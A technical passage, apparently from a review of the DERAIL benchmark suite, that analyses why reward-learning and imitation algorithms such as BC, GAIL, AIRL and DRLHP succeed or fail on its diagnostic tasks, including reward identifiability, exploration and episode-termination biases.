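The other results are harder to interpret. BC matched the expert, so the demonstrations were sufficient. Most of the remaining algorithms fell short, including versions of GAIL and AIRL whose rewards could depend on the action. Either the reward or the policy could have caused this.

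There is good reason to suspect both reward inference and policy learning, since each is harder than BC. BC only has to learn a linear rule, which adds up the first 25 numbers, subtracts the last 25 and checks the sign. A reward model has to learn how state and action interact, because the right action depends on the state. A reward that just added a score for the state to a score for the action would always rank the same action highest. Reinforcement learning has to discover the correct action from a reward that may still be changing, whereas BC is given it for every example.

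PPO generally did well on the true reward, so the learned reward is the more likely cause of the failures, although PPO had the advantage of a fixed target. The implementation also matters, since the Stable Baselines version of GAIL did significantly worse than the other two. DRLHP improved significantly after two modifications that made its policy explore more but did not change the form of the reward model. Freire and colleagues think the comparisons may have become more balanced. If so, DRLHP learned a poor reward because its policy supplied poor data, and it would be misleading to blame only the reward model or only the policy.

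A simple additional measurement would separate the two errors. Because the episode has one step, the optimal policy for a learned reward picks the action with the higher learned reward. An experimenter could therefore estimate $J(\pi_{\text{learned}})$ without any reinforcement learning, by drawing 1,000 random states and counting how often the correct action has the higher learned reward. Suppose an agent chooses the correct action 80% of the time. If the correct action has the higher learned reward in 95% of states, the reward error is 0.05 and the policy-learning error is 0.15. If that figure is 80%, the whole shortfall is reward error. The check would suit AIRL and DRLHP better than GAIL, whose classifier loses its information about the task as the learner approaches the expert.

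Freire and colleagues suggest that the gap makes scaling GAIL and AIRL to high-dimensional inputs a promising research direction. They may be right, but they report results for only one input size, and state and action would interact even with two inputs. Repeating the task with two, ten and fifty inputs would show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of inputs.

### What unlimited data can determine

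InitShift is an extreme case of a general problem called partial identifiability, in which even unlimited data would leave several possible rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) characterise this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

For a perfectly optimal expert, the possibilities have a simple description. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, represent a policy by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, the discounted share of time it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Apart from a constant factor, its expected return is the sum of $r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ over all states and actions, which they write as $r^\top d$. The expert's occupancy $d_e$ is optimal for a reward $r$ exactly when

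$$r^\top d_e \geq r^\top d \quad \text{for every achievable occupancy } d.$$

The rewards that satisfy this condition form the feasible reward set. A constant reward always belongs to it, because every policy earns the same return under a constant reward. Ng and Russell pointed out this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2000. It remains a practical problem because, as Kim and colleagues note, a solver may return a constant reward depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

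In InitShift, if only the leaves carry reward, the condition requires the expert's leaf to be at least as good as the other three. Of the 24 ways to rank four leaves without ties, the 6 that put the expert's leaf first are consistent with the demonstrations. Three of those 6 rank the learner's two leaves in the wrong order.

Kim and colleagues study whether several imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set. Each demonstrator $k$ comes with a number $\epsilon^k$, an upper limit on how far its return falls below the best possible. The algorithm keeps only the rewards that respect every limit, so a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if

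$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{Z}|},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the new demonstrator's limit, $\alpha$ the share of time it spends on state-action pairs that nobody has visited, and $|\mathcal{Z}|$ the number of pairs already visited. This uses a scale on which all rewards are non-negative and add up to 1.

A demonstrator who visits new pairs can exclude rewards that earlier data could not. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited only 20 pairs, and a candidate reward is 1/20 on each of those pairs and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal for this reward, so their data cannot exclude it. A new demonstrator who spends 10% of its time on other pairs falls short of the best return by 0.1/20 = 0.005. If the limit on its shortfall is below 0.005, the reward is no longer feasible.

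Imperfect demonstrations do not always contain the missing comparison. In InitShift, a second demonstrator might start at the root and collect the +1, with a known shortfall of at most 1. This excludes rewards under which the +1 leaf is far worse than the best leaf, but the neighbouring leaf could still be better. Someone must also supply valid limits on the shortfall, since one that is too strict could exclude the true reward.

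Under further conditions, Kim and colleagues can guarantee that every reward left in the feasible set makes the truly optimal demonstrator's policy optimal, even if that demonstrator supplied no data. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based estimators make an error that does not shrink, even though the feasible set comes arbitrarily close to this ideal. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from the estimator rather than the data. But the guarantee concerns the optimal demonstrator's own behaviour, which in InitShift is compatible with either ranking of the learner's leaves.

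An expert's errors are more informative if their frequency follows a known rule. Suppose the expert in InitShift followed the maximum-entropy formula. It would reach the +2 leaf in 68% of episodes, the +1 leaf in 25%, and each −1 leaf in about 3%. An algorithm could then infer that the expert prefers the +1 leaf to the neighbouring −1 leaf, and that their rewards differ by 2, the logarithm of the ratio between their frequencies. DERAIL's demonstrations lack this information because the expert always chooses the best leaf.

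Even a complete record of such an expert would not determine the reward uniquely. In the causal entropy model, choose any number $V(s)$ for each state and define

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Every choice of $V$ gives a reward that produces the same policy $\pi$. In the environment where the expert acted, these rewards differ only by potential shaping, so they rank policies identically. They may rank policies differently if the transitions change.

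Preferences can determine more about the reward, depending on how people or programs make them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers one clip to another equals the difference between their total rewards. With unlimited comparisons, an algorithm can therefore recover the difference in total reward between any two clips it compares. In InitShift, the judge would choose the +1 leaf over the −1 leaf 88% of the time, which again implies a difference of 2.

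A judge who always chooses the clip with the higher true return reveals only the order of the returns. The judge picks the +1 leaf every time, and would do the same if the rewards were +100 and −100. The Bradley–Terry fit keeps improving as the gap between the learned rewards grows, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. The order is enough in InitShift, because the agent only has to pick the better leaf.

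Ranking paths correctly may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an algorithm is given error-free comparisons of only the three paths in the RiskyPath table, and learns a reward of 0 for the waypoint, 1 for the goal and 0.6 for the trap. The lucky path then totals 4, the safe path 3 and the unlucky path 2.4, which agrees with every comparison. But the gamble averages 3.2 under this reward, so an agent that optimises the reward perfectly will take it. The reward error is 3 − (−198) = 201. Comparing an episode spent at the waypoint with one spent in the trap would prevent the mistake. The waypoint episode has a true return of 0 and would be preferred, so the trap's learned reward would have to fall below the waypoint's, which makes the safe path optimal again. In DRLHP, however, that comparison can occur only if the policy happens to stay at the waypoint during training.

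## Tasks that expose weak policy learning and exploration

DRLHP solved InitShift because its own policy reached both of the leaves that mattered. On a harder task, the policy may never reach the states that people would need to compare, and then the reward model stays wrong however accurate their comparisons are. Branching tests for this problem. NoisyObs, Parabola, ProcGoal and Sort make other demands on the agent, and BC's results on them show when copying actions is not enough.

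### Branching

In Branching, the agent chooses between two actions ten times in a row. A wrong choice leads to a dead end, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only after ten correct choices. A random policy succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The training budget allows 50,000 episodes, so an agent that kept choosing at random would reach the goal about 49 times.

Algorithms that learn from demonstrations tended to do well. BC only has to copy the expert's route. GAIL and AIRL get feedback long before the goal, because their classifier can distinguish a learner in a dead end from an expert who never enters one. But an algorithm can score highly here without having located the reward. In the task's specification, action 1 is correct at every step, so a learned reward for taking action 1 everywhere produces perfect play. On InitShift, the same kind of reward led to worse-than-random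 returns.

DRLHP scored lower than these methods. Unsuccessful episodes all have a true return of 0, so comparing two of them gives no information about the goal. If the policy acts at random, only about 1 pair in 500 contains exactly one successful episode. Freire and colleagues note that DRLHP has to find the goal several times before its reward changes much.

The policy doesn't stay random for long either, because it trains on the reward model's outputs. Suppose the model's arbitrary early outputs tilt the policy towards the wrong action, so that it chooses correctly only 40% of the time. The expected number of successes in 50,000 episodes falls from 49 to 5. At 30%, it falls to 0.3. A modest error in the reward can therefore remove the evidence that would correct it. PPO on the true reward has an easier search because it receives 0 reward until its first success, so no misleading reward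 steers it away.

When a DRLHP run never finds the goal, its regret may thus consist entirely of reward error, even though poor exploration caused it. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of failed episodes would help. An experimenter could check this by adding a few successful episodes to the comparisons and changing nothing else. If DRLHP then learned the task, its reward model and optimiser were adequate and it had lacked the right data.

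### Where behavioural cloning succeeds and fails

BC's returns were close to the expert's on some tasks and close to a random policy's on others, with little variation between seeds. The table includes LargestSum for comparison.

| Task | What the agent observes | Available actions | Steps | BC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyObs | 2 coordinates and 20 noise values | 4 moves or stay | 15 | Near expert |
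| ProcGoal | Coordinates of agent and goal | 4 moves or stay | 30 | Expert |
| LargestSum | 50 numbers | 2 answers | 1 | Expert |
| Parabola | Position and 3 coefficients | Any real number | 20 | Near random |
| Sort | 4 numbers | 16 swaps | 8 | Near random |

Freire and colleagues attribute BC's failures to unfamiliar states. They think reward-learning algorithms handle these states better because learning a reward biases an algorithm towards goal-directed behaviour. If so, BC should do worst in tasks where most states are unfamiliar.

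ProcGoal was built for that situation. The agent starts at a random position on a large grid, with a goal ten moves away, and at each step receives a penalty equal to its remaining distance from the goal. There are 20,201 starting positions with 40 possible goals each, or about 808,000 combinations. The demonstrations contain about 16,700 episodes, so they leave out at least 97% of the combinations. BC still matched the expert, while most other algorithms got reasonable but lower scores that varied widely between seeds.

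Freire and colleagues suggest that BC may generalise more easily on ProcGoal because its states and actions are discrete. But BC also matched the expert on LargestSum, which has continuous states that practically never repeat. NoisyObs has continuous observations too, and the agent has to ignore the noise values in them as it walks from a corner of a five-by-five grid to the centre, where it earns 1 per step. BC came close to the expert's return. Freire and colleagues take this as evidence that supervised learning can be more robust to noise and more sample-efficient, but with so many demonstrations, the scores support only the claim about robustness.

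Unfamiliar inputs are thus not enough to make BC fail. On Parabola, a better explanation is that the demonstrations never show how to correct a mistake. The agent moves to the right by 0.05 per step and chooses how far to move up or down, aiming to follow a curve $p(x) = Ax^2 + Bx + C$ whose coefficients change from episode to episode. Its reward is minus the squared vertical gap between its height $y$ and the curve. (The appendix omits the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since the agent would then earn more by moving away from the curve.) Consider policies of the form

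$$a = p(x + 0.05) - p(x) + k\,[\,p(x) - y\,].$$

The expert always stays on the curve, so the bracket is zero throughout the demonstrations. Every value of $k$ therefore fits them perfectly, and supervised learning on them gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Once the agent is off the curve, however, each step multiplies the gap by $1 - k$. With $k = 1$ the gap closes in one step, with $k = 0$ it stays the same size, and with $k = -0.5$ it grows about 3,300-fold over 20 steps.

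In ProcGoal, a wrong step usually leaves the agent in a situation that some demonstration covers. The correct move depends only on the goal's position relative to the agent, and there are 221 such positions within ten moves. An expert that always moves horizontally before moving vertically passes through all of them.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives theoretical support for this distinction. It proves that in some smooth control systems, even ones where disturbances die out by themselves, the ratio of a simple imitator's error when it acts to its error on the expert's data can grow exponentially with episode length. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also shows that BC avoids the problem if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, which Parabola's are not.

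The exponential bound also applies to IRL if the algorithm learns only from recorded demonstrations. Most reward learners may therefore have done well on Parabola because they trained in the environment, rather than because of a bias towards goals. When GAIL and AIRL train, their errors move them away from the curve, and the classifier penalises the gap. Starting the demonstrations at random heights would test this explanation, because the expert would have to return to the curve. If BC then succeeded, the lack of such corrections in the original demonstrations would explain its failure.

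*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise argues that a different learning procedure can't keep errors from compounding exponentially. It instead studies having the policy commit to several actions at a time and collecting more exploratory data.

Even so, drift may not fully explain BC's near-random score. Because actions on Parabola are unbounded, a random policy's return depends on how widely its actions vary. If their standard deviation is 1, its squared gaps add up to about 214 on average. An agent that never moved up or down would total only 3.9, a normalised score of 0.98. With $k = 0$, BC would need an error of about 0.27 in the same direction at every step to do as badly as the random policy, and the expert's largest action is only about 0.15. So either the random actions had a standard deviation much smaller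 than 1, or BC's errors grew rapidly, or the implementation was faulty.

### Sort and the limits of the optimiser

In Sort, the agent has eight steps to put four random numbers in order by swapping pairs. Its reward at each step is the change in the number of correctly placed elements, plus 1 if the list is then fully sorted. Without discounting, the first term is potential shaping, which gives the agent frequent feedback without changing the optimal policy.

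BC failed to earn any reward on Sort, and compounding errors are an unlikely reason. A wrong swap produces another unsorted list, much like the ones that begin the demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also show that long episodes need not hurt BC. The older analysis bounds BC's regret by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{R\,H \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

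where $R$ is the largest possible return, $H$ the number of steps, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, they remove the factor $H$, provided that BC trains with logarithmic loss, uses the same policy at every step, and has the expert's policy among its candidates. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, regret did not grow with the length of the episode.

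More likely, BC never learned the rule for choosing a swap, which requires comparing the numbers with one another. The demonstrations may have made this harder. An expert that uses as few swaps as possible needs 1.9 on average and does nothing for the rest of the eight steps. A policy that always did nothing would therefore agree with the expert 76% of the time without sorting anything. But the expert also stays still for about two-thirds of each ProcGoal episode, and BC did well there, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Measuring BC's accuracy on new, unsorted lists would show whether it had learned the rule.

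The reward learners generally did reasonably well on Sort but fell short of the expert. PPO trained on the true reward also fell short in some runs, so part of the difficulty is optimisation, and PPO's return is a fairer standard here than the expert's. If a learner matches PPO, its score is not evidence of a faulty reward, even if it is well below 1.

DRLHP with a state-only reward outscored most other algorithms on Sort, with little variation between runs. Its comparisons between episodes are probably much more informative here than on Branching, because episodes often differ in how many elements end up in place. Freire and colleagues describe the true reward as state-only, though their formula depends on the change between two states. Their description is accurate for the reward without shaping, which is 1 for a sorted list.

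### The same algorithm in different code

GAIL from Stable Baselines scored significantly lower than the other two versions on NoisyObs, Parabola and ProcGoal, and lower than the imitation library's version on every task. The versions also differed in whether they were biased toward or against ending episodes early. On Parabola, the imitation library's AIRL performed almost as well as the expert, while Fu's original code did worse than a random policy.

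These gaps are large enough to reverse a comparison between methods. On Parabola, testing imitation's AIRL against Stable Baselines' GAIL would suggest that AIRL is much better at continuous control, while testing Fu's AIRL against imitation's GAIL would suggest the opposite. The better codebase also varies by task. Fu's AIRL beat imitation's action-dependent version on ProcGoal but lost to it on other tasks. A comparison that uses a single implementation of each method can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the code and its default settings.

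The same caution applies to BC, which Freire and colleagues tested only in the Stable Baselines version. The GAIL implementation that failed on Parabola came from the same library, so the two failures may share a cause in its code. Testing a second implementation of BC would be an easy way to check.

Better software engineering helps with part of this problem. Gleave and colleagues report that automated tests execute 98% of the imitation library's code and that they benchmarked its algorithms against earlier results. Such tests can reveal a broken function, but not a learning rate that works on one task and fails on another.

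### Repairing DRLHP

Freire and colleagues used the suite to investigate why DRLHP's results varied so much between runs. They suspected that the policy avoided whatever the reward model undervalued, leaving the compared clips too similar to correct the reward model.

Their first evidence came from an enlarged, seven-by-seven version of NoisyObs. They varied the number of noise values from 5 to 500 and ran DRLHP 24 times at each setting, for 3 million timesteps per run. Increasing the number of noise values lowered the best return and reduced the spread between runs. The mean return was higher with 50 noise values than with 5 or 500. With 5, some runs did very well but others failed, while with 500 even the best runs were mediocre.

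DERAIL conjectures that noise has two opposing effects. It makes the policy's behaviour more varied, which gives more diverse clips, but it also makes the true reward harder to recover. An experimenter who tried only 5 and 50 noise values might have concluded that irrelevant inputs help the reward model. If the conjecture is right, NoisyObs does not isolate robustness to noise when the learner is DRLHP, because changing the noise also changes the exploration.

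Freire and colleagues then tried three repairs, each intended to make the compared clips more varied:

| Repair | Higher returns on | Lower returns on |
|---|---|---|
| Slower policy learning | NoisyObs, and slightly on Branching | None reported |
| 10% random actions in compared episodes | NoisyObs, Branching, LargestSum | None |
| Exploration bonus | NoisyObs, Branching, LargestSum | Parabola, ProcGoal |

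Slower learning keeps the policy close to its random starting point for longer, which gives the reward model more time to train on varied behaviour. The policy's behaviour still narrows eventually, which may be why the gain on Branching was modest.

Random actions gave the most stable results, matching or beating the original DRLHP on every task. This fix is also the most informative about the cause because it changes which episodes the judge compares but not the reward model or the policy's learning algorithm. The improvement must therefore begin with better comparisons.

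Branching also shows the limits of random actions. Suppose the policy gets only the last of the ten choices wrong. If 10% of actions are random and half of those are correct by chance, about 3% of compared episodes reach the goal, which is plenty for the reward model to learn from. But if the policy has settled on the wrong action at all ten steps, the probability of reaching the goal is $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Random actions can correct a policy that is nearly right or keep an undecided one from committing too early, but they are very unlikely to fix one that is wrong at every step.

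The exploration bonus uses random network distillation, in which one neural network learns to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar inputs and serves as the bonus. Freire and colleagues trained the predicting network only on episodes submitted for comparison, so the policy receives a bonus for behaviour that the judge has seldom seen, even if the policy has produced it often.

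Freire and colleagues think the bonus made the agent explore too much on Parabola and ProcGoal, where there is almost always something new to visit. If they are right, the low returns don't imply a worse learned reward. The policy maximises the sum of the learned reward and the bonus, so it may keep visiting new states even when the learned reward is accurate. Training a new policy without the bonus would show how much of the drop in returns came from the learned reward.

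The imitation library has an option similar to the random-action repair. It can generate a fraction of its trajectories partly at random, but the default fraction is zero. An example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* sets it to 5%. In those trajectories, the agent switches between the learned policy and a random one, and tends to stay with each for several actions. Such stretches of random behaviour can take the agent further from its usual path than isolated random actions would.

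### Later work on choosing comparisons

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tested the same mechanism with far fewer comparisons. The method trains a small population of agents, usually three, on a shared reward model. One agent maximises the learned reward alone. The others also earn a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest of the population, but only while their learned return is at least 90% of the first agent's. This limit is meant to prevent the aimless exploration that may have hurt DRLHP's bonus.

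In a two-dimensional navigation task, Driss and colleagues compared PB² with QPA, an earlier method that draws its clips from a single agent's current behaviour. After the same four initial comparisons, both had learned to favour the upper left of the map. After 20 comparisons, QPA still favoured that area, while PB² had found the high-reward region in the upper right. This illustrates the trap that Freire and colleagues described, but it is only one case.

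The average returns are less clear-cut:

| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 |
| 2D navigation | 6 | −141 | −285 |
| 2D navigation | 8 | −179 | −235 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −127 | −112 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 19 | 31 |
| PointMaze | 12 | 85 | 64 |
| PointMaze | 16 | 132 | 116 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146 | 111 |

PB² led in six of the eight cases. But each mean comes from only five runs, and the spread between runs was often larger than the gap between methods. In the navigation task, QPA had caught up with PB² at ten comparisons, which suggests that diversity matters most when feedback is very scarce.

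Driss and colleagues also tested the common practice of training several reward models and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They gave each agent its own reward model but no diversity bonus. On simulated walking tasks, this method performed much like QPA, and they conclude that the models become too similar to produce varied behaviour. The method did relatively better in navigation, where it scored −168 with six comparisons, much closer to PB² than to QPA.

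On the walking tasks, PB² had little advantage over QPA when the simulated judge made no mistakes. The advantage grew when the judge answered at random for clips with similar returns. With a similarity threshold of 10%, PB² reached a return of about 750 on one task, against roughly 400 for QPA. Varied clips therefore also help by being easier for the judge to tell apart. DERAIL's comparisons were error-free and could not have shown this benefit, so its case study may understate the value of its repairs when the judges are human.

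More variety is not always better, however. *OPRIDE* (2026) points out that choosing comparisons on which reward models disagree can refine the reward in regions that the optimal policy never visits. Its method instead selects from a fixed dataset the comparisons that are most informative about the optimal policy. Because the dataset is fixed, the supply of clips does not depend on the current policy, but no selection rule can help if the dataset contains no successful behaviour.

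*SENIOR* (2025) addresses excessive exploration with a bonus for states that are common in preferred clips but rare in the agent's recent experience. The bonus shrinks exponentially during training, so the policy eventually optimizes mainly the learned reward. On Branching, though, the bonus would give little guidance until a comparison included a successful episode.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines randomised exploration with a statistical method for choosing informative comparisons, and proves bounds on the resulting regret. The proofs assume a reinforcement-learning procedure that can optimise the rewards it receives. The guarantees therefore cover exploration and reward inference but not policy learning, so a practical system can still fail if its optimiser does not optimise the reward well.

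## Good scores that do not come from a learned reward

A high score can be as hard to interpret as a low one, because an agent may do well even when the algorithm has inferred little about the reward. The way episodes end, a score visible on the screen, or a well-chosen dataset can each reveal the task. An experimenter can test for this by removing the clue, or by replacing the learned reward with a useless one, and seeing whether the score drops.

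### Episode endings as a clue

In CartPole, a standard test, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. It earns 1 per step, and the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, the agent loses 1 per step until the car reaches the hilltop, which ends the episode. Both tasks have a variable horizon, so any constant positive reward makes balancing the pole optimal, because the agent can collect more only by lasting longer, and any constant negative reward makes a fast climb optimal. The developers of the imitation library therefore warn that an algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Such a constant has zero reward error, even though the algorithm has learned nothing else about the task.

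Adversarial methods may not even have to learn the sign, because the formula for the reward can supply it. Let $D$ be the classifier's probability that a piece of behaviour is the expert's. Three formulas are in common use:

| Reward | $D=0.1$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ | Sign | Effect on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Always positive | Prolongs them |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Always negative | Ends them early |
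| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ (AIRL) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either | Depends on $D$ |

The reward's sign matters because most implementations assign zero reward after an episode ends. The agent can therefore gain by prolonging episodes when the reward at each step is positive, or by ending them early when it is negative. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the untrained learner. The agent may then learn to end episodes quickly instead of imitating the expert.

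Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the positive bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner takes a detour, returning once from state 2 to state 1 before finishing. An ideal classifier for these two paths outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Under $-\log(1-D)$ these steps earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print base-10 logarithms, which shrink all the rewards by the same factor.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are

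$$\text{direct: } 0.693 + \gamma(1.099) = 1.78, \qquad \text{detour: } 0.693 + 0 + \gamma^2(0.693) + \gamma^3(1.099) = 2.44.$$

The detour has a higher return, even though the classifier has correctly identified the step back as something the expert doesn't do. The direct route would have the higher return only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.73.

The same bias can help. Kostrikov and colleagues ran GAIL on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, with an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for everything. The agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step, so it got no information from the demonstrations. Its return was around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and higher than BC's. BC had to learn from demonstrations that kept only every twentieth step, which makes the constant reward look better by comparison. Experimenters should still compare GAIL's score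 on Hopper with this return of about 1,000, not with zero.

### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

Freire and colleagues adapted the three-state example into a pair of DERAIL tasks. The first state always leads to the second. From there, one action leads back to the first state and the other ends the episode. An episode lasts at most ten steps, and each step has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The table gives the returns of three simple policies, with normalised returns in brackets.

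| Policy | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| Never ends the episode | 10 (1.0) | −10 (−3.3, clipped to −1) |
| Random | 3.9 (0) | −3.9 (0) |
| Ends it at the first chance | 2 (−0.3) | −2 (1.0) |

The GAIL implementations from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version in Fu's code did the reverse. Either task alone would have made at least one biased implementation look perfect, so the tasks are useful only when run together.

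If a learned reward is positive at every step, a policy that never ends the episode is optimal for it. On EarlyTerm− this policy's regret is 8, all of it reward error, so a better optimiser would not help. The classifier cannot penalise a step under $-\log(1-D)$, because the reward never falls below 0, but it can deter an early ending under $\log D$, which has no lower limit. To do so, it has to be very confident. If $D$ is 0.5 for everything the expert does on EarlyTerm+, ten steps give a total reward of −6.9. Ending after two steps then gives a higher total unless $D$ for the ending action is below about 0.002.

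DRLHP's results on both tasks varied greatly between runs. Freire and colleagues trace this to an implementation that compares only clips of equal length. In EarlyTerm+ every clip of $k$ steps has a true return of $k$, so every comparison is a tie. The reward model therefore keeps its randomly initialised values, and the agent succeeds if they happen to favour the right behaviour. More such comparisons would not help, because adding a constant to every step's reward does not change how clips of equal length compare, and here only that constant matters. Comparing whole episodes would reveal it, since a ten-step episode earns 10 in EarlyTerm+ and a two-step episode earns 2.

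### Learning a reward for the end of an episode

Kostrikov and colleagues repair the bias by giving the end of an episode a learned value. They treat it as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and let the classifier assign that state a reward, $r_{\text{abs}}$. If $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the final step, the return from that step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots)\, r_{\text{abs}}.$$

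With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factors in the bracket sum to 99, so even a small reward for the absorbing state adds a lot to the return. The classifier can recognise this state from an extra input that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the expert finishes quickly, reaching the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and earns a high reward.

In the three-state example, suppose the classifier outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state, so each step there gives a reward of 0.693. The detour still gains 0.66 along the way, but it reaches the absorbing state two steps later, which loses 1.35, so the direct route is now better.

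Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets provided 600 demonstrations. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and no repair, the agent failed completely, while the repaired algorithm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The algorithm also reuses old experience, which cut the number of interactions it needed by a factor of about ten on average. That reduction comes from better policy learning, so it isn't evidence that the repair works.

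The repair has practical drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that it turns a finite-length task into an infinite-length one and requires additional code around each environment.

The repair also leaves the clue in place, and as imitation's developers observe, it only ensures that all algorithms can exploit the clue equally. A repaired algorithm could master CartPole by learning that the expert's episodes last a long time. This helps someone who wants a balanced pole, but not an experimenter testing whether the algorithm can infer a reward.

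### Fixed-length environments

The stronger remedy is to make every episode equally long. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 so that the agent could learn the task only from human feedback. The imitation library's developers recommend evaluating reward and imitation learning only in environments with fixed-length episodes. By default, the library stops with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or DRLHP on a task whose episodes vary in length. The check does not apply to BC or DAgger, which learn from individual transitions and so cannot exploit episode length.

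Users can switch the check off, and the developers list three reasons to do so: to study the bias itself, to test that the code runs, or to train on a task where the end of an episode reveals little of what matters. Their example of such a task is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. Knowing that falling is bad barely helps it solve the cube. The developers still ask researchers to disclose what the episode endings reveal.

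Ending episodes early speeds up reinforcement learning because the agent spends less time in situations it can no longer influence. Fixing the episode length removes a misleading source of success, but it may also increase policy-learning error. For a fair comparison, an experimenter would also train an agent on the true reward in the modified environment.

The seals package contains fixed-length versions of common robot benchmarks. The *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes two further changes. The first removes the score wherever it appears in the agent's observations. If a game displayed its score on the screen, a reward model could learn to read the number instead of evaluating the play. The second ensures that the observation contains everything needed to compute the true reward. Otherwise, an algorithm could fail because the observation lacked information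 it needed to learn that reward. For example, part of Hopper's reward is its forward speed, which a reward model could not represent without observing forward motion.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how much more CartPole can test once its endings are gone. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each exactly 200 steps long, in a version where the pole can swing below the track. From this one recording and a set of preferences they trained agents for three different goals:

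| Goal | Steps in the recording | Steps by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Swing it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Swing it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The figures are the average number of steps, out of 200, on which the behaviour occurred. Since the environment and the data were the same for all three goals, the differences in behaviour must come from the preferences, and a constant reward could not produce them.

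### Datasets on which useless rewards succeed

Shin and colleagues trained their agents with offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded transitions and never acts in the environment. The experimenter labels each transition with the learned reward, then runs the algorithm on the labelled data. Offline training creates another way to succeed without a good reward, because the recorded behaviour may already be mostly good.

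To measure the effect, they took 17 datasets, mostly from the D4RL collection, and replaced every reward with 0 or with the dataset's average. They then trained agents with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher reward. If every reward is 0, AWR reduces to behavioral cloning (BC). On many datasets, the agents did about as well as agents trained with the true reward, or better.

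They filtered the datasets by how much the useless rewards hurt:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{average}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}),\, 0\big)}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{average}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})}$$

Each $J$ is a return under the true reward, and $J_{\text{random}}$ appears to be the return of a policy that acts at random. They kept datasets with a degradation above 20%. The next table shows why this matters when evaluating a reward learned from preferences. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100. The middle column, calculated from their returns, gives the score for the better of the two useless rewards. The last column gives the score for their method when it uses comparisons on which several reward models disagreed.

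| Dataset | Useless reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 94 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 114 |
| Maze2D, small maze | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | −11 | 86 |
| Traffic merging, random | −73 | 89 |

The score of 86 in the medium maze is strong evidence that the learned reward was useful, while the 103 on HalfCheetah's medium data is almost no evidence either way. Without the middle column, the method would seem most successful on HalfCheetah and least successful in the medium maze. In a study with six participants, human comparisons brought the return in the medium maze to 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and at most 34.5 for the useless ones.

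The filter works because the maze recording shows an agent travelling to many random destinations, so a policy needs the reward to identify the right one. When a recording shows a single expert, a policy can score well just by copying that expert.

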